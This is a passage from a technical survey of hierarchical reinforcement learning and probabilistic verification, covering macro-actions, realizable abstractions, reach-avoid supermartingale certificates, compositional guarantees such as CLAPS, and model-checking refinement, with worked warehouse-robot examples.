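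The number of exit states also affects how many macro-actions the designer needs. Hauskrecht and colleagues generate a macro-action by assigning an estimated value to each exit state and solving the region as a small MDP, with that value as the reward for leaving through that state. If every estimate is within ε of the true optimal value, one macro-action per region is enough, and the coarse optimum is within 2εβ/(1 − β) of the fine one. If every macro-action also takes at least τ steps, the bound tightens to 2εβ^τ/(1 − β^τ). With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.95, the first bound is 3.8. With τ = 20, the second is 0.11, because the error affects fewer decisions.

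A designer can't know the true values of the exit states without first solving the problem, but one who knows their range can try every combination of values on a grid. If values lie between 0 and 20 and the grid spacing is 1, a room with four exit states needs up to 160,000 macro-actions, and a square with 80 exit states needs up to 20^80, or about 10^104. The number is usually smaller because many combinations produce the same policy.

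A method that takes less computation uses one macro-action for each exit state and one for staying inside the region. It worked well in the mazes but has no guarantee. A robot heading for the east door may slip towards the north door and turn back, even when either door would do.

### When the division pays for itself

Preparing macro-actions can take longer than solving the original problem, so Hauskrecht and colleagues tested them on sequences of 25 tasks in the same maze, each with a randomly placed goal. For each task, they restored all the original states in the region containing the goal and kept only boundary states elsewhere.

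| Maze | Preparation (s) | Time per task, fine model (s) | Time per task, macro-actions (s) | Tasks before it pays | Average cost of the solution, fine / macro-actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 cells, 4 regions | 5.52 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 22 | 5.96 / 6.01 |
| 66 cells, 7 regions | 12.62 | 2.61 | 2.04 | 23 | 8.55 / 9.73 |
| 121 cells, 11 regions | 24.47 | 5.94 | 4.89 | 24 | 9.96 / 10.72 |

These mazes are tiny, and the saving is only about a fifth per task. But the break-even point hardly changes as the maze grows, which is encouraging for larger problems. Verification results can be reused in the same way. If someone rearranges the shelves in one room, the results for the other 11 rooms remain valid.

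Region size therefore involves a trade-off. Larger regions tend to have fewer boundary states in total, which makes the coarse model smaller, and a change is more likely to fall within only one or two of them, but smaller regions are quicker to re-analyse. Hauskrecht and colleagues left open how to choose the size.

A similar result holds for learning, where Drappo, Metelli and Restelli (2024), in *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning*, bound a learner's regret, the total value it loses compared with the best policy. Over K episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, ordinary learning has regret of order H√(SAKH). With O ready-made options and an average of d option uses per episode, the order is H√(SOKd). Suppose the warehouse has five actions and five options (four doors and the bay), and each trip has a limit of 200 steps and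 uses options six times. The options then multiply the bound by √(6/200), or about a sixth.

That assumes someone supplies the options. Drappo and colleagues note that if the learner also has to find them, solving the subproblems can be as hard as solving the whole problem. Their guarantee for that case also assumes that the best policy within a subproblem is part of a best overall policy. This assumption would fail if, for example, the fastest way across one room put the robot in the path of a forklift in the next.

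### The entry-state problem

One way to handle too many boundary states is to merge them, for instance by treating every way through a doorway as one coarse state. However, an option may work better from some of the merged states than from others.

Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur (2021), in *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that can't drive backwards. The coarse state specifies which doorway the robot is in but not which way it faces. Driving to the next doorway on the right is easy if the robot faces right, but much harder if it faces left. The direction it faces depends on where it came from, so the coarse model's transition probabilities depend on the past, and the model is not Markov. Giving each heading its own coarse state would fix this, but it would require infinitely many states because headings are continuous.

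A robot near the edge of a doorway is more likely to hit the wall, so its position within the doorway matters. The coarse model is Markov only if each option has exactly the same transition probabilities and rewards from every state in a region, which is close to requiring a bisimulation.

### Planning for the worst entry state

Jothimurugan and colleagues' conservative planner, robust abstract value iteration, accepts that the states in a region differ and works with bounds. The user marks out a finite number of disjoint subgoal regions, such as doorways, which needn't cover the whole state space. Each option starts in one subgoal region and stops on entering another. For each region r, option o and next region r′, the planner takes the lowest value, over all the states s in r, of

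T(s, o, r′) = Σ γ^t · Pr(o stops in r′ after t steps, having started in s),

where γ is the discount factor. It does the same for the reward collected on the way. It then solves

V_low(r) = max over o of [R_low(r, o) + Σ T_low(r, o, r′) · V_low(r′)]

by value iteration, and picks the option with the best lower bound in each region. A second calculation with the highest values gives an upper bound.

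The proofs show that this controller achieves at least V_low(r) from every state in r, which matters most for a safety claim. The reasoning is the same as assuming the worst forklift cell on entry to a room, and it can be just as pessimistic. If an option leads east from half the states in a region and north from the other half, its lower values for east and north are both 0, even though the robot always goes one way or the other.

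A separate theorem bounds how far the controller falls short of the best controller that uses the same options. Let ε_T and ε_R be the largest gaps between the upper and lower values of T and of the reward, and let n be the number of regions. The shortfall is at most

((1 − γ)ε_R + nε_T) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ − nε_T)),

provided that nε_T is less than 1 − γ. With nine regions and a discount of 0.95, ε_T has to be below about 0.0056. But if a trip takes 11 steps from one state and 12 from another, the two values of T are 0.569 and 0.540, and the gap of 0.028 is already five times too large. The lower bound V_low doesn't depend on this condition, so the controller may still have a useful guarantee when the theorem can't show that it is near-optimal.

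Under further assumptions, the theorem compares the controller with the best policy of any kind. The fine model must be deterministic and give a reward only for reaching the goal, the options must be ideal, and every path from start to goal must pass through a permitted sequence of subgoal regions. Doorways satisfy the last requirement because the robot can't leave a room any other way.

Computing exact lower values over a continuous region is usually intractable. Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest estimating them from samples, but a sample can miss the worst state, and then the guarantee no longer holds. Most of their experiments use a different algorithm, alternating abstract value iteration, which has no guarantee. It plans with average values over the states where the robot tends to enter each region. Since the plan affects where the robot enters each region, the algorithm alternates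 between planning and re-estimating those averages.

They tested it on mazes of 9 and 16 rooms and on three tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. Performance was poor when they turned off the re-estimation. In an example of the entry-state problem, the robot often got stuck against walls at the edges of subgoal regions, in states that the initial estimates had hardly sampled.

They also compared three ways of placing the regions in the room mazes. Placing them at doorways gave the highest discounted reward. Using whole rooms worked badly, probably because the states in a room differ so much. With small squares in the room centres, which aren't bottlenecks, the robot learned quickly but took longer routes, though it still reached the goal with an estimated probability of 1. They conclude that keeping regions small matters more than placing them at bottlenecks. Even randomly placed small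 squares worked in the nine-room maze, but they needed many more samples.

In the one test of the conservative planner, an obstacle in the middle room made one of the learned options cause a collision. The planner needed only a few samples to find a route around that room by reusing the other options.

### Realizable abstractions

Another remedy is to include the previous region in the coarse model. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) makes the coarse transition probabilities depend on both the current region and the previous one. The warehouse's doorway states already include this information, since the door identifies the room the robot came from. The paper leaves out earlier regions because they give much less information about the entry state and would make the model cumbersome.

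Cipollone and colleagues use options that begin when the system enters a region from a given neighbour and stop as soon as it leaves. In *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*, Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020) had earlier tied options to a division of the state space in this way and given necessary and sufficient conditions for them to preserve near-optimal behaviour in a finite MDP. Cipollone and colleagues add an explicit coarse model and define how closely it must match what the options can do.

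Suppose an option starts in entry state s of region r. Two quantities describe what it achieves:

- h(r′ | s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · Pr(the option leaves r at step t, into region r′);
- V(s), the expected discounted reward that it collects inside r.

The coarse model has a counterpart of each, h̃(r′) and Ṽ, for every coarse action a. Its discount γ̄ may be lower than γ, because a coarse step can stand for several fine ones. If we ignore the previous region, the formulas are

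h̃(r′) = (1 − γ) · γ̄T̄(r′ | r, a) / (1 − γ̄T̄(r | r, a)) and Ṽ = R̄(r, a) / (1 − γ̄T̄(r | r, a)),

where T̄ and R̄ are the coarse transition probability and reward. The denominators account for coarse steps that stay in r. For example, with γ̄ = 0.9 and a 1/6 chance of moving to r′ at each coarse step, h̃(r′) is (1 − γ) times 0.15/0.25, or 0.6(1 − γ).

Now take a coarse action a in region r, entered from region p. It is (α, β)-realizable if there is a single option that satisfies both of these conditions from every state where the system can enter r from p:

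- (1 − γ)(Ṽ − V(s)) ≤ α;
- h̃(r′) − h(r′ | s) ≤ β for every other region r′.

The coarse model is (α, β)-realizable if this is true for every action and every pair of distinct regions. The conditions limit how far the option can fall short of the coarse prediction, but allow it to do better.

The paper illustrates this with a small grid, a discount of 0.95 and three regions. In one layout, the system can enter region 1 from region 2 at two places that are far apart. It reaches region 3 in 11 steps from the nearer entry, for an exit value of 0.95^11, or about 0.57, and in 21 steps from the other, for about 0.34. A coarse model that predicts 0.6 is off by 0.03 for the near entry and 0.26 for the far one, so it is not realizable if the permitted shortfall is 0.09. The model is realizable in another layout, where the entries are close together. Knowing the previous region doesn't help with the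 first layout, because both entries come from region 2, but it would help to split region 2 so that each half leads to one entry.

These exit values leave out the factor 1 − γ that the definition includes, which matters a great deal for the main theorem. With the factor included, 0.57 and 0.34 become 0.028 and 0.017, and the permitted shortfall of 0.09 becomes a β of 0.0045.

### What the bound on the loss amounts to

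The theorem says that if a controller carries out a coarse policy with the options that realize it, its value is below the coarse prediction by at most

α/(1 − γ)² + β|S̄| / ((1 − γ)²(1 − γ̄)),

where |S̄| is the number of regions. The proof goes crossing by crossing. The probability of each possible next region, suitably discounted, can be too low by β/(1 − γ). There are at most |S̄| such regions, and each is worth at most 1/(1 − γ̄) in the coarse model. Errors from later crossings add up too, and the discount limits their sum to another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

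With γ = 0.95, γ̄ = 0.9, three regions and α = 0, the bound is 12,000 times β. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so no policy in the fine model can have a value above 20.

| Permitted shortfall in exit value, without the factor 1 − γ | β | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.09 | 1,080 |
| 0.23 (the gap between the two entries) | 0.0114 | 137 |
| 0.09 | 0.0045 | 54 |
| 0.0033 | 0.00017 | 2 |

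Taken literally, a β of 0.09 places no constraint on exit values, since they can't exceed 0.95. The example's intended tolerance gives a bound of 54, which is still more than the largest possible value. To guarantee a loss of at most 2, exit values have to match to within about 0.0033. One extra step on an 11-step crossing changes the exit value by 0.028, more than eight times that margin.

Part of this looseness comes from the last step of the proof, which allows for crossings that take only one time step. If every crossing takes at least 11 time steps, 1 − 0.95^11 can replace one of the factors 1 − γ, and the bound drops from 54 to about 6.3. Hauskrecht and colleagues' bound improves with longer macro-actions for the same reason.

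The coarse model could also predict a lower value. If it predicts 0.34, the exit value from the far entry, then β can be 0 for that action. If we do the same for every action and reward, the controller is certain to do at least as well as the coarse model predicts. The conservative planner takes the same approach, and it may be enough for a safety claim.

Its drawback is that the coarse model no longer shows how good the best controller could be. For that, Cipollone and colleagues require the model to be admissible, meaning that for every option, some coarse action has predictions at least as high from every entry state. The coarse optimum is then an upper bound on the fine one, and a controller that realizes the coarse optimum is within the theorem's bound of the best possible. In the grid with distant entries, an admissible model must predict at least 0.57, so the shortfall from the far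 entry is at least 0.23 and the bound is at least 137. Adjusting the coarse probabilities cannot fix this, because the division into regions causes it.

Every MDP homomorphism and stochastic bisimulation is a realizable abstraction with α = β = 0, but some perfectly realizable models are neither. The definition therefore allows coarse models to represent more, in particular regions that take many steps to cross.

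The paper also gives a learning algorithm, RARL, which takes the division and a coarse model as input. For each coarse action, RARL learns an option that maximises reward inside the region, subject to minimum exit values. If the reward is lower than predicted, RARL corrects the coarse model and plans again. With high probability, it is near-optimal in all but a bounded number of episodes. This number grows with the number of coarse actions to realize and falls if several regions are alike, because similar regions can share samples and options.

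RARL can't redraw the regions, and it assumes from the start that the model is admissible and that its transition probabilities are realizable. It also relaxes the definition by averaging over entry states instead of checking each one. The loss bound still holds only if the average uses the distribution of entry states that the final controller produces. An option learned in one room can change how the robot enters the next, so RARL has to assume that options learned earlier remain good enough.

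### When a coarse model can have a shorter horizon

A shorter planning horizon corresponds to a coarse discount γ̄ below γ. Cipollone and colleagues prove that an admissible model can have one only under two conditions. Let h(r | s) be the discounted share of time that an option spends inside region r. Then for every option and every entry state,

h(r | s) ≥ (1 − γ̄) · max{1, V(s)}.

If an option leaves after exactly n steps, h(r | s) is 1 − γ^n, so γ̄ can't be lower than γ^n. When γ is 0.95, a region that takes at least 23 steps to leave would allow a coarse discount as low as 0.31. If some option can leave the region in one step, the coarse discount can't be lower than γ.

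This is restrictive because a robot that has just entered a warehouse room can step straight back through the door, so the shortest stay is one step, however large the room is. An admissible model of the warehouse therefore has to keep γ̄ = γ. The designer could rule out immediate reversals, but the comparison would then cover only policies that never turn back at a door. The theorem about the loss doesn't require admissibility, so the designer can still use a lower coarse discount for a guaranteed minimum.

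A shorter horizon also requires sparse rewards. If the robot earns 1 at every step inside a region, V(s) equals h(r | s)/(1 − γ), and γ̄ again has to equal γ. A requirement written as "one point for every step without a collision" therefore rules out a shorter horizon, but a single reward for reaching the bay does not.

### Safety as a discounted value

An exit value combines delay and danger in one number. A value of 0.57 may describe a robot that always leaves after 11 steps, or one that leaves after a single step with probability 0.6 and otherwise crashes, since 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. A tolerance on exit values therefore permits some extra collisions. Even the strict tolerance of 0.0033 would allow an 11-step crossing to fail about 0.6% of the time when the coarse model predicts no failures, which gives a 3.5% chance of a collision over six crossings.

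Making "collided" a separate region doesn't solve this. The definition only limits how far h can fall below the prediction, so if the coarse model predicts 0 for the collision region, any collision probability satisfies it. The collision probability is limited only by how far h can fall below the predictions at the other exits.

If the only reward is 1 for reaching the bay safely, a proven lower bound on the discounted value is also a lower bound on the probability of success, because discounting can only reduce the value. But at a discount factor of 0.95, the 138-move trip has a value below 0.001 even if success is certain, so the bound is too low to be a useful guarantee.

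Raising the discount to 0.9999 brings that score up to 0.986 but makes the loss bound much weaker. With twelve regions, values of at most 1 and crossings of at least 23 steps, even the sharper form of the bound guarantees a loss below 0.01 only if exit values are accurate to about 0.000002. This is because the bound allows for errors over hundreds of crossings, although the robot makes only six. If we count the crossings instead of relying on the discount, the same argument gives a required accuracy of about 0.00014. For a safety proof, it therefore makes more sense to certify an undiscounted success probability for each option and count the options the robot uses.

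## Certifying each option and combining the results

To guarantee the robot's whole trip, we need a lower bound on each option's success probability that holds from every state where the option can start, and a rule for combining those bounds. When a room has 160,000 states, a model checker can calculate the probabilities directly. A robot whose position and speed vary continuously has infinitely many states, so researchers often use a certificate, a function on the states that implies the bound.

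### Reach-avoid supermartingales

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner et al., 2022) introduced a certificate for reach-avoid properties called the reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM). A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value is never higher than its present value.

Fix a policy and a probability p below 1. A continuous function V on the states is an RASM if

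- V is at least 0 everywhere;
- V is at most 1 in every starting state;
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state;
- there is some ε > 0 such that, from every state outside the target set where V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after one step is at least ε below its present value.

They prove that if such a function exists, then from every starting state the system has a probability of at least p of reaching the target without entering an unsafe state.

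We can prove this by following V along a run and stopping when the run enters the target or V reaches 1/(1 − p). Until then, V falls by at least ε per step on average, and since it can't fall below 0, the run eventually stops with probability 1. V starts at 1 or less and never rises on average. If it had more than a 1 − p chance of reaching 1/(1 − p), its average would exceed 1, which is impossible. So with probability at least p, the run ends in the target without passing through an unsafe state, because V would have reached 1/(1 − p) there and the run would have stopped.

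A robot starts in cell 1 of a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 4. There is a door in cell 0 and an open stairwell in cell 4. At each step the robot moves one cell towards the door with probability 0.9 and slips one cell towards the stairwell with probability 0.1. The function V has the values 1/3, 1, 3, 9 and 27 in cells 0 to 4. From cell 2, the expected next value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, which is 40% below the current value of 3, and V falls by the same percentage in expectation from cells 1 and 3. V's value of 27 at the stairwell is more than 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25, so V certifies a success probability of at least 0.96.

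The exact probability is 0.9988, so this certificate overstates the risk by a factor of more than 30. A steeper function, which grows by a factor of 8 per cell instead of 3, certifies 0.998. With a factor of 9 or more, V no longer falls on average, so it gives no guarantee.

The guarantee has to hold for every entry state, so the worst entry state determines it. If the option may also start in cell 2, V has to be at most 1 there as well. Dividing the steeper function by 8 achieves this, but it lowers the stairwell's value from 512 to 64 and the guarantee to about 0.984.

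Since the last condition applies at every step, the certificate also accounts for a fall halfway through the option, which a table of end states can miss. The certificate doesn't limit the length of a run, but the same condition bounds the chance of missing a deadline. V starts at 1 or less and decreases by at least ε per step on average, so the average run lasts at most 1/ε steps, and the chance that a run is still going after T steps is at most 1/(εT). For the first corridor certificate, ε is 0.4, so the robot succeeds within 250 steps with probability at least 0.96 − 0.01 = 0.95.

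RASMs generalise two older kinds of certificate. A Lyapunov function, the standard tool for proving that a deterministic system stabilises, must decrease at every step, which is generally impossible with random disturbances. A stochastic barrier function is an RASM with no target set and ε = 0, so it can prove that a robot avoids the stairwell but not that it reaches the door.

### Checking a neural certificate

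In the corridor we could write V down by hand. For harder systems, Žikelić and colleagues train two neural networks together, one for the policy and one for V. A separate program, the verifier, checks whether V meets the conditions. If it finds a state where V doesn't, it adds that state to the training data, and the loop repeats with a finer grid until the check succeeds or time runs out.

The first condition holds automatically because the last layer of the network can only output positive numbers. For the starting and unsafe states, the verifier divides the state space into grid cells and uses interval arithmetic. It passes each cell's range of inputs through the network, layer by layer, to get a range that is certain to contain every output. If the top of that range is at most 1 for every cell that touches the starting set, the second condition holds. The verifier checks the third condition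 the same way, using the bottom of the range for cells that touch the unsafe set.

The expected decrease is the hard part, since there is no formula for the average of a neural network over random next states. The verifier splits the range of the noise into intervals, bounds V on each and weights the bounds by their probabilities. It does this only at the grid points, where it demands a larger drop than the definition does:

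expected next value of V < present value of V − τK, with K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1).

Here τ is the greatest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of V, the dynamics and the policy, which limit how much each function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Moving from a grid point to a state within τ of it changes V by at most τL_V. It also changes the action by at most τL_π and so the next state by at most τL_f(1 + L_π), which changes V at the next state by at most τL_V L_f(1 + L_π). These two changes in V add up to at most τK, so if V drops by more than τK between the grid point and its next state, it must also drop from every state within τ of that grid point.

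Suppose L_V is 5, the other two constants are 1 and τ is 0.01. Then K is 15, and V must fall by more than 0.15 at every grid point. In a square 3 units wide, a grid with a spacing of 0.01 has about 90,000 points. A four-dimensional grid with the same width and spacing has about 8 billion. With the certificate, the amount of computation no longer grows with the length of a run, but it still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The training penalises large Lipschitz constants so that the grid can be as coarse as possible.

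With a limit of three hours per run, the method certified success probabilities of 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for balancing a pendulum and 90.4% for steering past two obstacles. An extension of an earlier method, which proved reachability first and then computed the safety bound, certified 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two tasks and failed on the third.

They also tried to certify policies that had received a fifth of the usual initial training. The search for a certificate failed on all three tasks when they held the policy fixed. When they let the policy change along with the certificate, they obtained 96.7% for the two-dimensional system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but the search still failed for the pendulum. A team that already has a trained controller may therefore have to modify it to get a certificate. When the search fails, the algorithm returns "unknown",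 which doesn't mean that the controller is unsafe.

### Testing as an alternative

Running an option many times and counting the successes is much easier than certifying it. Testing needs only a simulator or the real robot, while the certificate needs a formula for the dynamics, a Lipschitz constant for that formula and the exact distribution of the noise. If the noise in the real building has a different distribution, the proof doesn't apply there.

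Options with no time limit are hard to test. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, point out that statistical methods usually require a finite run to be enough to show whether the system has met its specification. A robot still circling after 1,000 steps has neither reached the door nor hit anything, so that run is inconclusive. Setting a deadline solves this because a late arrival then counts as a failure.

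A more serious limitation is that combining options requires a bound for each entry state, while tests from randomly chosen entry states estimate only an average over them. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the number of runs.

### The composition rule

Suppose each option succeeds with probability at least p from every state in which the previous option can end. Then n options in a row all succeed with probability at least p^n. If the options have different bounds, we multiply those instead.

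The options don't have to be independent for this to hold. How the robot crosses room 5 may affect how difficult room 6 is, but only through the state in which it enters, and the bound for room 6 covers every such state. An average success rate over those states would not be enough. If an option succeeds from 99 of the 100 cells in a doorway and fails from the other, its average success rate is 0.99, but the pair always fails if the previous option always ends in that one cell.

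The table gives the probability each option must achieve for an overall success rate of 95%, and the value V must then reach in the unsafe states. The last column applies the rule to options with a bound of 0.93, close to the best result of the 2022 experiments before any repair.

| Options in a row | Needed from each | V in unsafe states | Overall bound if each has 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9898 | 98 | 0.70 |
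| 6 | 0.9915 | 117 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.9990 | 975 | 0.03 |

The options don't have to share the permitted failures equally. The warehouse trip still reaches 95% if one of its six options reaches only 0.96, provided the other five reach 0.9979 each. But a few weak certificates quickly use up the permitted failures, and a long chain needs very strong ones.

### CLAPS

Žikelić and colleagues combined RASMs in this way in an algorithm called CLAPS (Compositional Learning for Probabilistic Specifications). CLAPS allows random disturbances, whereas earlier methods for verifying a combination of neural policies assumed deterministic dynamics.

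The user writes a specification in SPECTRL, a language for tasks made of reach-avoid steps, which can be sequential or alternative. CLAPS turns the specification into a graph without loops. Each vertex is a region of states, and each edge is the task of getting from one region to the next while avoiding an unsafe set. An edge policy must work from every state in its starting region, which is also the target region of the edge before it, so the graph satisfies the composition rule's condition by construction.

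CLAPS goes through the vertices in order from the start. For each edge into a vertex, it searches for the highest probability for which it can learn a policy and an RASM, and multiplies this by the bound already found for the edge's starting region. It keeps the highest product over all the incoming edges as the new region's bound. If a region's bound is already below the probability the user asked for, later edges can't raise it, so CLAPS doesn't train policies from there. The final controller follows the best route, switching to the next policy whenever it enters a new region.

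Because long chains need strong certificates, the paper also derives a better bound from the same kind of function. Let λ be the minimum of V in the unsafe set, and suppose that V falls on average by a factor of at least γ at each step, with γ below 1. The success probability is then at least

1 − γ^N / λ, with N = (λ − 1)/(L_V · Δ), rounded down,

where Δ is the largest distance the system can move in one step. The original bound is 1 − 1/λ. V can rise by at most L_V · Δ per step, so a run needs at least N steps to become unsafe, and on each of them it has to go against the average decline. In the corridor, the first certificate has γ = 0.6 and the robot needs at least three slips to reach the stairwell. With N = 3, the bound improves from 0.963 to 0.992.

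Žikelić and colleagues illustrate the gain for their own test environment with γ = 0.99, Δ = 0.1 and L_V = 5. At λ = 100, the bound rises from 0.99 to 0.9987, which would otherwise take a λ of about 750. These figures seem too optimistic, because they keep L_V at 5 however large λ becomes. The environment is a square 3 units wide, so no two states are more than 6 units apart in horizontal plus vertical distance. With L_V at 5, V can rise by at most 30 across the square, so λ can't exceed 31. A larger λ requires a larger L_V, and N can never exceed the distance to the unsafe set divided by Δ. Here that is at most 60, and 0.99^60 is about 0.55, so at this γ the new bound can cut the certified risk by at most about 45%. The actual gain is probably smaller, since the walls are much closer than 6 units.

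The environment has nine rooms in a 3 by 3 grid, and the walls are unsafe. At each step the agent moves by up to 0.1 units in each direction, plus some random noise. It starts in a small square in the middle of one corner room and has to reach a similar square in the opposite corner room. The vertices of the graph are the squares in the middle of the nine rooms.

A single policy trained for the whole task occasionally collided with a wall, and the 2022 method failed to certify any success probability for it. Given up to four hours per edge, CLAPS certified nine edges, with bounds between 57.7% and 75.1%. Its best route uses three edges with bounds of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which give a bound of 33.0% for the whole task. The route through the bottom right room, which looks simplest, was unavailable because CLAPS could not certify all of its edges.

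A 33% guarantee is far better than none as a demonstration, but it is too low to justify deploying a robot. A 95% overall guarantee would require about 98.3% on each of the three edges. The true success rate is probably much higher than 33%, because none of the combined policy's runs plotted in the paper touches a wall.

The results also show that dividing a task too finely weakens the overall bound. CLAPS certified a bound of 57.7% for a policy that goes straight from the starting room to the room two places along. Going through the room in between takes two edges with bounds of 75.1% and 71.4%, which multiply to only 53.6%. Each extra edge makes the product looser, so the best division uses the longest options the certificates can handle.

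### Setting the requirements during training

CLAPS gets whatever probability it can from each edge. A designer who needs 95% overall might prefer to start from that figure and work out how reliable each option has to be. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis et al., 2021) develops a framework for this, and *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal et al., 2023) extends it to agents that see only part of the state.

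The controller consists of subsystems. Each subsystem is an option with a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit, and it succeeds if it reaches an exit state in time. For any two subsystems, either all of the first one's exit states must be entry states of the second, or none of them may be. This rule acts as the interface between subsystems, because it makes the same choice of next subsystems available from every exit state of a given subsystem.

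The coarse model is a parametric MDP, meaning that some of its probabilities are unknowns. Its states are groups of fine states from which the same subsystems can start. Choosing subsystem c leads to its exit group with probability p_c and to a failure state with probability 1 − p_c. Every failure is final in this model, even when the robot ran out of time but could have continued.

Neary and colleagues prove that if every subsystem c succeeds with probability at least p_c from each of its entry states, then under any high-level policy for choosing subsystems, the real success probability is at least the coarse model's. In the proof, every successful path in the coarse model corresponds to a set of fine paths that is at least as probable. These sets don't overlap, so their probabilities can be added. The theorem extends the composition rule, which covers a single fixed route, to random choices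 and routes that return to the same place.

To find the requirements, they treat each p_c as an unknown and look for the smallest total that still achieves the overall target. Let x(s, c) be the expected number of times that the controller uses subsystem c in coarse state s. For every coarse state s other than goal and failure,

Σ x(s, c) = start(s) + Σ x(s′, c′) · p_c′,

where start(s) is 1 in the starting state and 0 elsewhere. The sum on the left runs over the subsystems available in s, and the one on the right over those that lead into s. In other words, the robot leaves each state as often as it arrives. The corresponding sum for the goal must be at least 0.95, or whatever the target is. The problem is harder than ordinary linear optimisation because it multiplies unknowns together, but a commercial solver found global optima for the coarse models in their experiments.

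The algorithm then trains the subsystem that is furthest below its requirement, tests it and solves the problem again. It never sets a requirement below what a subsystem already achieves, since that would save nothing. Once a subsystem has used up its training allowance, its measured success rate becomes the upper limit on its requirement. The other requirements then have to rise, or the plan has to take another route. The loop ends when the predicted success rate reaches the target or the problem has no solution.

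### The labyrinth experiments

The main test is a labyrinth with 12 subsystems, some of which must cross rooms with lava. The grid version has 1,600 states, and each action has a 10% chance of having the effect of a different action. The target is a 95% chance of reaching the goal without touching lava.

The algorithm first planned the shortest route, which passes through the lava rooms and uses four subsystems. The subsystem that crosses the upper lava room needed a success probability of about 0.97, but after 500,000 training steps it succeeded in 88% of tests. The algorithm then switched to a longer route around the lava, which uses five subsystems, and required a success probability of 0.99 from each. This matches the composition rule for five options and an overall target of 95%. The algorithm trained these subsystems until the predicted success rate passed 95%, and it never trained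 some of the subsystems that neither route needed.

The divided system needed fewer than 2 million training steps, while a single policy needed about 30 million. In a version where the agent rolls a ball with continuous position and speed, the divided system met the target after 450,000 steps, and the single policy still hadn't met it after more than 13 million. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because they gave the divided system the entry and exit states in advance.

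Another experiment used an agent that sees only an image of its immediate surroundings. The subsystem for the upper lava room now reached 94%, and the coarse model predicted 91% for the whole route, so the algorithm again switched to the longer route. The agent can't always tell from an image that it has reached an exit state, and the experiment assumes that something else stops the subsystem at the right moment.

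The last experiment used four labyrinths made by rearranging the same six rooms. The second labyrinth reused two subsystems from the first and needed only one new subsystem. Without taking any steps in the fourth, the algorithm predicted that existing subsystems would meet the 95% target there.

All of these predictions rest on estimated success rates. The theorem assumes that each p_c is a true lower bound for every entry state. In the grid labyrinth, Neary and colleagues estimated p_c as the average success rate over 300 runs from randomly chosen entry states, and one bad entry state among many would hardly change that average. They call the estimates rough, particularly in the continuous labyrinth, where each subsystem has infinitely many entry states. The predictions for the grid closely matched the success rates they measured for the whole system, which is good evidence that the estimates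 were adequate there but doesn't prove that the system meets its 95% target. The paper's statement that the system in the second labyrinth "is guaranteed to" meet its specification holds only if the estimates are true lower bounds.

| | CLAPS | Neary and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Success of one option | Proof for every entry state | Estimate from random entry states |
| Combination of options | Proof | Proof, if the estimates are true lower bounds |
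| Time limit for an option | None | Fixed in advance |
| Required knowledge of the system | Dynamics, noise distribution, Lipschitz constant | A simulator |
| Result for the whole task | At least 33.0%, by proof | Over 95%, by estimate |

The two approaches can be combined because a certificate could provide the p_c used in the theorem. An RASM has no time limit, so the designer would have to subtract the chance of a late arrival, which is at most 1/(εT). But with bounds like those in the nine rooms, the optimisation problem would have no solution at 95%.

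### Choosing where an option should end

Both methods require each option's exit region to be fixed in advance, but a region that is easy to reach may be a poor place to start the next option. Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026) instead calculate suitable exits in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*. They work with deterministic systems and give each state a value, which is the margin by which the best controller can complete the task from there. The task is achievable from a state if its value is at least 0.

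The robot may have to visit a shelf and a scanner, in either order, without a collision. Sharpless and colleagues prove that this task has the same value as a single reach-avoid task with a modified target. The robot must reach either the shelf or the scanner in a state from which it can still safely visit the other. Applying the theorem repeatedly breaks a long task into a graph of simpler ones. With N places to visit in any order, the graph has 2^N − 1 values to calculate, but if the order is fixed, its size grows in proportion to N. In simulations, their learning algorithm handled up to 128 places in a fixed order.

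The same work shows why we can't certify reaching and avoiding separately. There may be one controller that always reaches the shelf and another that never collides, but none that does both. The value of the combined task can therefore be lower than the value of either reaching or avoiding alone.

The algorithm only approximates these values with neural networks, and Sharpless and colleagues measure success rates rather than prove them. They also note that their equations become inequalities when the system is random. The robot then has only some probability of finishing from each exit, so an option has to balance the probability of reaching an exit against the probability that the next option succeeds from there. If the robot can reach one side of a doorway with probability 0.99 and cross the next room from there with probability 0.90, it succeeds at both with probability 0.891. If it can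 reach the other side with probability 0.95 and cross from there with probability 0.99, aiming for that side raises the probability to about 0.94.

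## Checking and refining a hierarchical model with a model checker

If the fine model is finite and written down, a model checker can build a coarse model from it and refine the coarse model until the bounds are tight enough to decide the property. It can refine the coarse model by splitting regions, or by keeping the regions and analysing some of them in more detail.

### Splitting regions after a false alarm

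Chadha and Viswanathan adapted counterexample-guided refinement to MDPs. The procedure is a loop:

1. Group the fine states into a few regions and build the coarse model.
2. Check the property. If it holds, it also holds for the fine model, and the loop ends.
3. If it fails, extract a counterexample, which is a small part of the coarse model that violates the property.
4. Test whether the fine model can behave in the same way. If it can, the violation is real, and the loop ends.
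5. If it can't, split regions to rule out the false counterexample and return to step 2.

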